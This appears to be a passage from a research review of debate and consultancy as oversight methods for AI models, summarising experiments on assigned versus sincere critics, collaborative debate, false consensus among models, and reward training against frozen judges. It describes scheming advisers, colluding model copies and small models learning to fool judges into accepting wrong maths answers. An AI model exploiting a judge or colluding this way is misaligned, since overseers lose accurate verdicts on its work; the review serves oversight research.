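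Other models behaved differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro, instructed to hold the false beliefs, improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. A model that sticks to a false belief may also just be following its instructions, so these results don't show how a model would treat a false belief it picked up in training.

The judges' confidence was little help in identifying their mistakes. After debates in which Claude Sonnet 4 held a false belief, it was right 8% of the time but reported an average confidence of 80 out of 100. Gemma's average confidence stayed above 93 in every version of the experiment. A supervisor who double-checked only the verdicts these models were unsure about would have missed most of their mistakes.

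## Does it matter whether an AI holds the view it argues?

In most debate experiments, the researchers assign one debater to argue for a false answer. Nemeth's experiments suggest that people benefit less from an appointed critic than from a sincere one. With AI models, assigning the sides may also make debate look more reliable than it is.

Developers usually train models to be truthful, which may make them poor advocates of answers they would reject. Carro and colleagues therefore tied each debater to a general statement in their 2026 science debates, worried that the two would otherwise drift towards the same position and merely word it differently. Kenton and colleagues also note that this training may handicap a model that has to defend a false answer. A system that believed its wrong answer, or wanted to deceive the judge, might be harder to beat.

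### Letting the adviser choose

Assigned sides also affect the baseline. Fabien Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, objected that assigning an adviser the wrong answer half the time makes it look less useful than it could be, and proposed a different procedure:

1. The adviser picks an answer and writes a justification.
2. A weaker judge reads it and estimates how likely the answer is to be right.
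3. The adviser receives that estimate as its reward, so it learns to pick answers it can defend convincingly.
4. After training, the supervisor simply accepts the answer the adviser picks.

The adviser doesn't have to be sincere. Roger considered systems that might be scheming, meaning they pursue hidden goals while appearing cooperative. Such a system might prefer to give the false answer, but if the true one is easier to defend, training will push it towards the true answer. If both are equally easy to defend, it can give the false answer every time, which is worse than choosing at random.

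Roger argues that this procedure can beat debate when the judge is erratic. Suppose the judge's rating of an argument varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, and arguments for the true answer are rated 0.2 higher on average. If the judge rates the two sides of a debate independently, the true side gets the higher rating 56% of the time. An adviser that can't predict the random variation still scores higher on average by defending the true answer, so it should always choose that answer. It can also work through a difficult calculation before committing to an answer, while an assigned adviser has to defend its side whatever the calculation shows.

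The example assumes that reading the two arguments together doesn't help the judge, which Roger acknowledges is unrealistic. One commenter on the proposal argued that the whole point of debate is to let the judge compare the arguments. A judge who knows little mathematics might accept a proof that √3 is rational as readily as a proof that it is irrational, and notice the problem only when reading the two together.

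Another commenter, who had run consultancy experiments, defended the coin toss because it stops a judge from scoring well just by agreeing with an adviser that is usually right. This makes it easier to measure how much the judge learns from the arguments. Roger accepted this as a way to diagnose problems with debate. But a developer deciding whether to use debate still needs to know whether it beats an adviser that can choose its answer.

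### Open formats without training

Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy and open debate in 2024. In open consultancy, the adviser defended the model's own answer to the question. In open debate, one debater defended that answer and the other had to oppose it.

They selected the transcripts from their experiments with assigned sides in which the assigned side matched the model's own answer. They did not generate new arguments or train the adviser as Roger proposed. Because the model was assigned a side in every transcript, their results can't show whether a model argues differently when it is free to choose.

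The model's own answer was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the questions with images. Debate had clearly outperformed assigned consultancy, but open debate had no such lead over open consultancy. With a hidden article, judges were more accurate after open consultancy than after open debate. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges did worse with debate.

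But debate was much better at exposing the model's mistakes. In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to believe the adviser when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they rejected far more of the wrong answers, though they also rejected somewhat more of the right ones.

Average accuracy can hide this difference. Suppose an adviser is right on 84 of 100 questions. A judge who always agrees scores 84% and catches none of the 16 errors. If a debate leads the judge to reject 8 of the wrong answers and 8 of the right ones, the judge still scores 84% but catches half the errors.

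### Do models argue better for what they believe?

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model argues more persuasively for a position it already favours. They started with 300 moral dilemmas and contentious questions, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who needs to pass an exam. Four models answered each question five times and then answered a reworded version. The researchers dropped every question on which rewording changed any model's answer, leaving 145.

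They treated the stable answers as beliefs. They acknowledge that stability is a fairly weak test, since a model could repeat an answer for many reasons. But it is stricter than asking only once, as Kenton and colleagues did.

The researchers then asked the models to choose a side to defend. When the models read a description of a judge who would dislike their usual answer, they often switched to the side the judge would prefer. They rarely switched without the description. A model that chooses its side to win may therefore choose one it would reject if asked directly.

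In the debates, each model argued both sides of every question against each of the others. The researchers told the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to be objective rather than play the character in the description. They rated the models' persuasiveness with Elo scores, which are also used in chess. A player with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for their own view. They also won more often with their own view when they were the only adviser.

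However, when Carro and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare arguments that the same debater had written for and against its own view, it generally rated the arguments against that view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. The debaters also attacked their opponents more when they argued against their own view. Carro and colleagues suggest that this might resemble lying in people, which takes effort and often produces more elaborate stories, but they are unsure whether the comparison holds for AI.

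Both results could have a simpler explanation, which is that the judge, Haiku, may have shared most of the debaters' moral views. Debaters would then tend to win when arguing their own view because Haiku already agreed with it. They might also need more evidence to defend the unpopular side, and still lose. On a given question, Haiku chose the same side in 78–86% of its verdicts, whichever models were arguing. Many of the questions, such as whether a personal trainer should lie about having extra qualifications, had an obvious answer.

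A better test would find questions on which two models disagree, have both argue for the same side, and see whether the model that holds that view argues more persuasively. Until someone runs such a test, the evidence that belief itself makes AI models persuasive is weak. The questions in this experiment also had no agreed right answers, so it can't show whether sincere debaters make judges more accurate.

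If believing an answer makes a model more persuasive, it would make sincerely wrong models more convincing as well as correct ones. Experiments in which models are assigned to lie would then underestimate the danger from sincere mistakes.

### A critic that is free to agree

In the open debates of 2024, one side still had to oppose the other, whatever its own view. Elasky and colleagues removed this requirement in their 2026 experiments on proposer-critic debate. The proposer and critic were copies of the same strong model. After two rounds of argument, a weaker model judged whether the answer was right and, separately, whether the critic's assessment was right.

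The instructions describe this as a collaborative review. Both participants can win if the answer is right and the critic agrees, but the critic loses if it opposes an answer the judge finds correct. As in many such experiments, these rewards exist only in the prompt.

The baseline was open consultancy. The judge could always see the full problem and the proposed answer, so it faced only a capability gap. The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver has to work out from a few examples how a grid of coloured squares should change. They measured the judges' macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones:

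| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 10.5 to 17.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 6.1 to 22.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 6.2 to 25.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | −0.9 to 3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | −3.4 to 3.1 |

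Debate helped three of the five pairs and made no measurable difference to the other two. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, because the judge then did better without a critic. Elasky and colleagues consider this the more reliable estimate, so they put the range of gains at 7 to 16 points.

The three successful pairs improved on open consultancy mainly because judges approved fewer wrong answers. These approvals fell from 16.0% to 8.7% of all verdicts for the larger Qwen pair, from 18.3% to 8.3% for Gemini and from 27.7% to 18.5% for Opus. The share of verdicts that rejected a right answer hardly changed.

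The extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gain, at least on code. Compared with a single adviser, double consultancy did not clearly help the larger Qwen judge, and the smaller one scored 5.6 points lower with it.

An earlier experiment used the same kind of debate on a different set of programming tasks. Judges approved 90% of the wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues blame the tasks, because judges often approved programs that followed the written instructions but failed a faulty test. When they reviewed all 1,140 tasks, they found at least one problem in 57%. The explanation is plausible, but they reached it after seeing the bad result.

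### What the critic has to add

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's objection instead of just reporting it.

The larger Qwen pair easily meets the first condition. Its judge had a macro-F1 of 0.66 when it saw only the proposed answer. The published error rates imply that the critic's own verdicts would have scored about 0.86. After a debate, the judge scored 0.83. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was at most negligibly better than the judge, so the judge had little to gain from the critic.

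For debate to help, the critic had to be better than the particular judge at checking answers. It wasn't enough for the critic to be better at checking answers than at producing them, since this was true of the debaters in all five pairs. When the researchers replaced the 35B Qwen judge with the 122B model, the judge's accuracy with a lone adviser rose, and the gain from debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3.

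To test the second condition, the researchers had a Claude Opus model review a sample of the judges' explanations. It recorded whether a judge had done its own checking, for example by tracing what a program would do with a particular input. Among correct verdicts, the rates were:

| Judge | Answer only | Lone adviser | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
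| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The two judges that did not benefit from debate checked less when there was a critic. In one case, a program should have printed 1 when given zero, but it printed 4. The critic pointed out the problem with zero but misstated what the program would print. The gpt-oss judge replied that the program had a special rule for zero, though it had none, and approved the program with 99% confidence. Working through the program's three lines would have revealed the error.

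The evidence for the second condition is weaker than for the first, because both conditions failed in the same two pairs. In the three successful pairs, the judges' scores after reading the critic were within three points of the critic's own. A judge could get the same result by copying the critic without checking anything, so the experiment can't show that checking produced the gain. Checking would matter most if the critic were deceptive, but none of these critics had instructions to deceive.

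Five pairs are also too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues call their rule a hypothesis. The successful pairs included the most capable models, which may differ from the others in many ways. No person checked the Opus model's reviews, although the drop from 82% to 16% is too large to be a minor labelling error.

The rebuttals added nothing measurable. In the three successful pairs, judges gave the same verdict after the full debate as after the critic's opening statement in 94–99% of cases. This may be because a judge can immediately check a counterexample or a wrong square in a grid. For tasks like these, a supervisor could save money by asking for one critique instead of a full debate. An argument about a scientific theory might need more replies.

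### Is this genuine dissent?

A critic that can agree resembles a sincere dissenter because its decision to object is evidence that the answer is wrong. In the larger Qwen pair, about 26% of the proposed answers were wrong. The critic objected to about 23% of all answers, and 85% of those objections were to wrong answers. An opponent assigned to attack every answer would have been right only about 26% of the time.

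Sincere critics still made mistakes. One traced a correct program, forgot a step and concluded that it would print the wrong number. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated its original trace. Critics rejected a right answer in at most 2% of the puzzles but in 3–11% of the programming problems, perhaps because it is easier to give a plausible but false account of what a program does.

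The critics also missed many errors. The Opus critic agreed with about half of its proposer's wrong answers. Two copies of a model are likely to miss the same errors, whereas a human dissenter often has different information or experience.

In Nemeth's terms, these critics were partly appointed, since the researchers asked them to review the answer but let them reach their own verdict. Nemeth did not test that arrangement. Her closest case was someone appointed to argue a view they already held, who was less effective than a spontaneous dissenter. An AI critic also takes no social risk by objecting.

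Nemeth found that a sincere dissenter made people think more for themselves, but two of the five AI judges did less of their own checking when a critic was present. Two others already checked almost every time, so a critic could hardly have made them check more.

Elasky and colleagues did not compare their critic with one assigned to object, so they can't say how much of the gain came from letting the critic agree. An assigned opponent might have found many of the same counterexamples, but it would also have had to attack every correct program.

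Assigned opposition has one advantage if the systems are untrustworthy. Two copies of a model that both aim to get a faulty program approved can agree that it is correct, and under the rules of this collaborative review, both would win if the judge believed them. An opponent that can win only by defeating the proposer has an incentive to reveal the fault.

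## Do AI debaters do better when told to seek the truth together?

Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with an answer. Collaborative debate goes further by letting either side concede, which can help a judge. Khan and colleagues noticed that their competitive debaters sometimes conceded, and did so much more often when defending the wrong answer, which made judges more accurate. They still considered this a failure, because they wanted debaters that could argue well for either side, and they chose instructions that made the debaters more persuasive.

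Another early experiment suggested that forcing a model to disagree could do harm. *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) tested a system in which an "angel" answered a question, a "devil" had to disagree, and a judge decided. All three were copies of GPT-3.5. The final answers were less accurate than the first answers alone, which Smit and colleagues attribute to the devil arguing against correct answers. Results improved when the agents were told to agree more often. However, if the first answer is usually right, a critic that mostly agrees may help just by leaving it alone.

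### Two models look for errors

Chen and colleagues compared collaborative debate with both competitive debate and consensus-seeking discussion. They used GPT-4 responses that people had already checked for errors. The responses came from three tasks, in which GPT-4 had to write a maths problem that met certain requirements, check claims against evidence, or decide whether a factual question was answerable.

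Two models first decide separately whether a response contains an error. If they agree, the system accepts their verdict without a debate. If they disagree, they debate, and a judge reads the transcript and decides. In the main experiments, the judge was a copy of the first debater.

The instructions call for "collaborative truth-seeking", though each debater still has a side to defend. In every round, a debater has to:

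1. name two to four tests that would settle the question, and apply them to both sides
2. quote the requirements that support its claims
3. state the opponent's strongest correct point, and either accept it or explain its limits
4. name one way its own argument could be wrong, which Chen and colleagues call a self-audit
5. give its current verdict and its confidence in it.

Suppose GPT-4 is asked to write a problem with a whole-number answer, but the answer is 7.5. The debater defending the response should discover this when it runs the test and admit that the response fails, though in a competitive debate it would have a reason to change the subject.

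A program also checks the quotations, as in the hidden-article experiments. It catches invented quotations but not misleading ones, since a debater can still quote a requirement that is irrelevant to the dispute.

Chen and colleagues ran each format ten times. The table gives the average F2 scores, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Debaters (the first also judges) | Better model alone | Collaborative debate | Consensus-seeking discussion | Competitive debate |
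|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1-70B | 81.0 | 83.5 | 82.1 | 62.1 |
| Llama 3.1-70B and GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 83.1 | 82.4 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Small | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.9 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.1-70B and Mistral Small | 77.3 | 79.8 | 77.2 | 60.8 |

Collaborative debate beat competitive debate by 12 to 37 points, partly because the rules differed. Competitive debate covered every response, so even when both models had found the same error, one had to argue that there was none. Collaborative debate skipped the cases on which the models agreed. When Chen and colleagues added this rule to competitive debate, its scores rose but stayed below those of collaborative debate for every pair of models. They were lower even than the scores of collaborative debate without the rule, so the rule can't explain the whole gap.

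The advantage over a single model was much smaller. When the two debaters were about equally good, collaborative debate between them beat the better one working alone by 2.6 or 2.1 points, depending on which model was the judge. With the weaker Mistral Small as a partner, Llama gained 2.5 points compared with working alone, but GPT-4o-mini lost 1.5.

Collaborative debate also scored only 0.6 to 2.6 points higher than consensus-seeking discussion. The large difference in this experiment was therefore between competitive debate and all the other setups, including a model working alone.

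The special safeguards (a quotation check, confidence ratings and a self-audit) made little difference. In a single run with Llama as judge and GPT-4o-mini as its partner, collaborative debate scored 86.2 with them and 85.6 without them, compared with 80.2 for competitive debate. Most of the benefit must have come from the remaining instructions or from skipping the cases on which the models agreed.

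Competitive instructions alone may make models less accurate. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) told four leading models that only one of them could win a discussion and that the platform would remove the losers. Accuracy on difficult search questions was 20%, compared with 24% in an ordinary discussion. On persuasive essays about social topics, the score for factual accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.26 out of 1, and the models exaggerated the value of their own contributions more. The effect may be smaller in a standard debate, because a threat of removal is more extreme than the usual instruction to win and these models had no assigned sides.

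### A score that rewards suspicion

Chen's F2 scores are hard to interpret because about 62% of GPT-4's responses contained errors. A judge who rejected every response without reading it would get an F2 of 89, which is higher than any score in the table above.

The F1 and F2 scores that Chen and colleagues published for a single run are precise enough to work out how many responses each method rejected. The following counts are for GPT-4o-mini debating Llama, with GPT-4o-mini as judge:

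| Task and method | Faulty responses rejected | Sound responses rejected | F2 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems: collaborative debate | 87 of 87 | 48 of 53 | 90.1 | 0.25 |
| Maths problems: competitive debate | 56 of 87 | 28 of 53 | 64.8 | 0.11 |
| Maths problems: GPT-4o-mini alone | 85 of 87 | 44 of 53 | 89.1 | 0.26 |
| Answerable questions: collaborative debate | 78 of 87 | 42 of 53 | 83.3 | 0.14 |
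| Answerable questions: competitive debate | 32 of 87 | 12 of 53 | 40.8 | 0.15 |
| Answerable questions: GPT-4o-mini alone | 68 of 87 | 39 of 53 | 74.7 | 0.05 |
| Either task: rejecting everything | 87 of 87 | 53 of 53 | 89.1 | 0 |

On the maths problems, collaborative debate caught every error, but it also rejected 48 of the 53 sound responses. On the answerability task, its F2 was twice as high as that of competitive debate, but the two formats were equally good at telling faulty responses from sound ones, as measured by the MCC. On the fact-checking task, collaborative debate rejected 128 of about 140 responses, and competitive debate was somewhat better at telling faulty responses from sound ones.

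For this pair at least, much of the lead in F2 reflects how readily the judge rejected responses. A supervisor who must not miss an error might prefer the format in which the judge rejects more responses, but rejecting every response would give the same protection without a debate.

Chen and colleagues also tested smaller models on harmful requests. Less than 0.3% of the requests succeeded against collaborative debate, compared with 7% to 30% against competitive debate. This result has the same weakness, because a system that refused every request would score even better.

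Maths problems with a definite answer avoid this difficulty, because a model can't score well on them by always giving the same verdict. On grade-school problems, with a budget of eight model calls, the better small model alone was right 91% of the time, compared with 90% for collaborative debate and 47% for competitive debate. On 30 much harder competition problems, collaborative debate solved six with the largest budget and three with smaller budgets, while the better model alone solved four. Collaborative debate avoided the large drop in accuracy seen with competitive debate, but there is little sign that it made the models better at maths.

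In most of these experiments, the judge was also as capable as one of the debaters, which isn't the situation scalable oversight has to deal with. Chen and colleagues tried a weaker judge, Mistral-7B, with two copies of GPT-4o-mini as debaters. Collaborative debate had an average F2 of 74.4, well above the 53.2 for competitive debate but below the 82.2 for GPT-4o-mini alone. When GPT-4o-mini was also the judge, collaborative debate scored 80.9, still less than the model alone. Chen and colleagues conclude that collaborative debate needs debaters that differ, so that one can notice what the other has missed.

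### What the theory assumes

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for collaboration, which consists of three propositions:

- In competitive debate, the judge can't do better than by ignoring the debate.
- Consensus-seeking discussion can lose information, because the participants drop the points on which they disagree.
- In collaborative debate, the judge does at least as well as by ignoring the debate, and does better if the messages contain new information about the right answer.

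The first proposition generalises Irving's hidden-coin example and applies when the judge can't check anything the debaters say. But the judges in Chen's own experiments could read GPT-4's response and see which quotations were genuine. When debaters can produce evidence that the judge can check, competition can help the judge, as it does in the economic models of rival sellers.

The third proposition relies on the collaborative payoff, which rewards debaters for informative messages. Collaborators are therefore assumed to want to inform the judge, and the argument can't show that telling an AI model to collaborate would give it this goal. These experiments also don't show whether the behaviour would persist through training, since they only changed the models' instructions.

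Chen and colleagues also make a less obvious assumption when they score competitive debate by its worst equilibrium for the judge and collaborative debate by its best. An equilibrium is a combination of strategies that no player can improve on by changing their own strategy alone, and a game can have several.

This choice matters because a message can be informative without being true. Suppose Alice sees the coin and always names the wrong side. If the judge knows this, her message reveals how the coin landed, so she earns the same payoff as an honest Alice. But a judge who doesn't know whether Alice names the right or wrong side learns nothing from her. If the messages can't be checked and we score collaborative debate by its worst equilibrium too, the judge again can do no better than ignore the debate.

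In practice, language models use words with their ordinary meanings, so a judge would rarely face this problem. Still, the proof shows only that debaters can be useful when they want to inform the judge and the judge understands them. It doesn't establish that collaboration is safer than competition.

### Looking for the crux

Another collaborative procedure, called disagreement resolution, borrows from how human mediators work. Two advisers try to reach agreement or, if they can't, to identify the crux of their dispute, the specific point on which it depends. Its designers published their experiments in July 2026.

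In a similar conversation technique called "double crux", two people look for a question where one answer would change one person's mind and the opposite answer would change the other's. If two programmers disagree about whether the averaging program is correct, the crux might be what it does with an empty list. They can then run the program on an empty list instead of repeating their general opinions of the program.

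Disagreement resolution works as follows:

1. Two AI advisers answer a question separately and explain their reasoning.
2. If they disagree, each reads the other's answer and reasoning.
3. Each lists every specific conflict between the two explanations and decides who has the stronger argument on each.
4. Each keeps its answer or switches to the other's, rewrites its reasoning, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
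5. They repeat this until they agree, or for at most five rounds.
6. A weaker judge reads their final answers and reasoning, and may accept or overrule them.

In one example, the advisers had to combine 3, 3, 7 and 7 to make 24, using each number once, and choose the intermediate result from a list. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly chose 3/7, since (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o chose 6 after a calculation that used only three of the four numbers.

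In the first round, each adviser found the other's argument convincing, so they swapped answers and still disagreed. In the second round, they swapped back. In the third, GPT-4o switched to 3/7 again, while Claude kept its answer and pointed out that GPT-4o had left out one of the sevens. The procedure reached the right answer, but the first two rounds brought the advisers no closer to it.

The main experiment used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly at graduate level, on which exactly one of the two advisers had started with the right answer. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and the small model Gemma-3-4B, which were right only 19.6% of the time without help. The average accuracy for each pair of advisers was:

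| Advisers | Better adviser alone | Double consultancy | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.4% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 64.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% |
| Both pairs | 64.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons, and in eight of those the difference was too large to attribute to chance. But debate was a weak baseline, succeeding only about half the time. Since one adviser was always right, picking one of the two answers at random would have done about as well.

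Disagreement resolution did less well against the other baselines. With GPT-4o and Claude, judges did better when the two advisers made their cases separately, in double consultancy, than when the advisers tried to resolve their disagreement. On the hardest set of questions, Claude started with the right answer 64% of the time, but judges were right only about 38% of the time after disagreement resolution. Only the GLM and Kimi pair did better together than its stronger member did alone, and by less than three points.

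A supervisor who doesn't know which adviser is stronger can't just follow the better one. A repeat of the experiment therefore used a selection of questions in which each adviser had been right about half the time. Disagreement resolution averaged about 59% across the 12 comparisons, while debate averaged 42%. This is the best evidence that the advisers moved towards the truth rather than just deferring to the stronger model. The benefit still depended on the questions, since GPT-4o and Claude reached only about 35% on the hardest set.

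### How much does the judge contribute?

A collaborative procedure can produce a right verdict in two ways. The advisers can agree on the right answer and the judge can accept it, or the advisers can fail to agree and the judge can pick the right side. The designers express this as a formula, which in simplified notation is:

accuracy ≈ a × T + b × D × q

Here *T* is the share of questions on which the advisers agree on the right answer, and *a* is the chance that the judge accepts an answer they agree on. *D* is the share on which they still disagree at the end. For those questions, *b* is the chance that the judge picks one of their two answers, and *q* is the chance that this pick is right.

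With GPT-4o-mini as judge, GPT-4o and Claude ended in agreement on 365 of 367 questions, and the judge accepted 363 of the 365 answers. GLM and Kimi agreed on 242 of 252, and the judge accepted every one. Together with the judge's accuracy, these figures imply roughly the following outcomes:

| Outcome | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers agree on the right answer | 59% | 66% |
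| Advisers agree on a wrong answer | 40% | 30% |
| Advisers still disagree | 0.5% | 4% |

For GLM and Kimi, *a* and *b* are both 1. If the judge is right about half of the remaining disagreements, the formula gives 0.66 + 0.04 × 0.5, or 68%, which matches the observed accuracy. A judge that settled all of these disagreements correctly would raise accuracy by only two points, or by 0.3 points for GPT-4o and Claude. The judge could have corrected many more mistakes by rejecting wrong answers that the advisers agreed on, but it almost never rejected anything.

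The designers present this as an advantage because even a very weak judge can get good results. In their experiments with GPT-4o and Claude, disagreement resolution beat debate by an average of 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but debate did better by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger levels of judge. Stronger judges can probably make use of a conflict between two arguments, which they can't do when the advisers settle the matter first.

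The judge's passivity is a serious weakness for oversight, because a judge who accepts whatever the advisers agree on isn't checking their work. The result can only be as trustworthy as the advisers. The designers also prove that no general guarantee can rule out harm when the judge is at least as capable as the advisers. For instance, two advisers who are each right half the time could always settle on the first one's answer, and a more accurate judge who accepted it would do worse than by working alone.

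The designers also prove that advisers will usually agree on the right answer if they are well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. The designers measure calibration with the Brier score, β, and the probability that the advisers agree on the right answer is at least 1 − 8β.

This guarantee is weak in practice. The experiment converted low, medium and high confidence into 25%, 50% and 75%, so even an adviser that was always right and always highly confident would have a β of (1 − 0.75)², or 0.0625, which guarantees success only half the time. The measured values ran from about 0.07 to 0.55, so the guarantee was below 50% for every adviser. The proof also works only if advisers abandon answers they consider unlikely. Otherwise an adviser could be perfectly calibrated by always giving wrong answers and reporting no confidence in them.

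### Do the advisers give way for good reasons?

A concession tells the judge something only if advisers give up wrong answers more readily than right ones. The designers counted how often each adviser kept or changed a right or wrong answer, and their figures imply these rates:

| Adviser | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
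| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o changed its answer almost every time, whether it was right or wrong, so the judge could learn almost nothing from its concessions. Kimi was much more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one. This probably explains why Kimi's pair did better, even though Claude and Kimi started with the right answer about equally often.

The advisers' confidence was of limited use for spotting a bad concession. They were reasonably well calibrated when they kept or adopted the right answer, but much less so when they kept or adopted the wrong one, because they were often still confident.

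The instruction to seek the truth may not have mattered much either. The designers instead told one adviser at a time to make the other feel validated and ready to agree. With GPT-4o and Claude as advisers on one set of 126 questions, accuracy was 67.5% under the normal instructions, 68.3% when GPT-4o sought agreement, and 67.5% when Claude did. Explicitly telling an adviser to resist flattery and put correctness first made no clear difference.

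Disagreement resolution may therefore have outperformed debate mainly because it let the advisers change their answers. The designers did not test a debate in which advisers received the ordinary competitive instructions but were allowed to concede, which would help separate the two explanations.

### False consensus

Researchers call it a false consensus when advisers agree on a wrong answer. A judge may be especially likely to miss the error, because agreement between two capable advisers looks like strong evidence. The designers of disagreement resolution warn that people could come to rely too much on such answers.

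Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, measured how often consensus-seeking discussion leads models to agree on a wrong answer. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B discuss 4,158 exam questions with ten options each. The models initially disagreed on 1,963 questions, and 469 of those discussions (24%) ended with all three giving the same wrong answer. The rate was 12% for maths and 35% for law, perhaps because a model can more easily prove a mathematical answer.

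Judging from the published counts, the three models were wrong about 5% of the time when they agreed from the start and about a quarter of the time when they first disagreed and then reached agreement. The disputed questions were probably harder, so the discussion may not have caused all of these errors. But a supervisor should give less weight to an agreement that models reach by talking than to one they reach separately.

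Models also tend to make the same mistakes before they talk to each other. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites Kim and colleagues, who analysed more than 350 language models and found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Discussion can pull a group towards an opinion its members already share. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) compared the majority view in groups of agents with the view the underlying model gave when asked directly. The two generally matched in 65% to 76% of cases, even though the agents had started with different evidence and positions.

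Neither collaborative procedure can correct a mistake that both models make at the start. Chen's version accepts any verdict the two debaters initially agree on. The disagreement-resolution experiment left out every question on which the advisers agreed or were both wrong, so its accuracy figures don't include such mistakes.

Supervisors can reduce the danger by looking at how confident the models are, as well as whether they agree. Wang and colleagues asked each model for the probability of every option and averaged the results. They kept every option whose average was above a threshold. They set this threshold using questions with known answers, so that the right answer would be kept about 95% of the time. If only one option remained, the system could act on it, but if several did, a person would have to decide.

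This method sent a question to a person 82% of the time when all three models agreed on a wrong answer, and 32% of the time when they agreed on the right one. A person would have had to review nearly 1,600 unanimous answers for a chance to correct 480 errors. Flagging every answer whose average probability was below 95% worked almost as well, flagging 79% of the wrong answers and 27% of the right ones. Wang's method flagged nearly everything in law, but only 11% of the unanimous wrong answers in maths.

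This check works only if the models report their doubts honestly. Disagreement resolution also assumes good faith, and its tests did not include advisers that were trying to deceive the judge. A judge that accepts nearly every answer the advisers agree on would offer little protection if they colluded.

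## What does training do to adversarial and cooperative formats?

In most experiments so far, the models' incentives existed only in their instructions. Using a format for training changes the models themselves. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to produce whatever scored well. Instructions affect how the model behaves at first, but the reward can gradually replace that behaviour.

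Training also changes what counts as success. A supervisor who uses debate to check an answer wants an accurate verdict, whereas a developer who uses it for training mainly wants a model that answers well, and may not need the critic afterwards. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind plan to use only the proposer's first answer when they deploy a model, so they don't mind if the critic lies as long as the proposer becomes more accurate.

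### How a model learns to exploit its judge

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and its judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The judge then accepts 66% of all answers. If the model learns to write wrong answers so convincingly that the judge accepts 90% of those too, its reward rises to 90%, even though its accuracy hasn't changed. To earn the same reward through accuracy alone, it would have to answer every question correctly.

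Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, observed this in two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on grade-school maths problems. The judges were frozen, meaning that training did not change them, and they saw each solution but not the right answer. These are some of the results after 150 training steps:

| Model | Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were right |
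|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

In one problem, three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The larger model worked out all three numbers correctly, added them up to 31 instead of 41, and still convinced the strongest judge.

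When Wang instead rewarded the larger model for right answers, its accuracy rose by about five points, so it could improve. The smaller model's accuracy did not measurably improve with either reward, so the judge can't be the only reason for that.

In all but one of Wang's 12 pairings, the judge was at least as large as the model it judged, so a judge can be exploited even when it isn't the weaker model. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less in the end, but 12 pairings were too few to separate the effect of the judge's quality from that of the gap in ability between judge and model.

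Tricks that work on a judge also carry over easily to new questions. Kenton and colleagues repeated part of their training with only a fifth of the problems. Models rewarded for right answers then did much worse on new problems than on practised ones, but the difference was smaller for models rewarded by a judge. The researchers suggest that a judge may have the same weaknesses on every question, while a mathematical skill helps only with some.

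### Adding a critic

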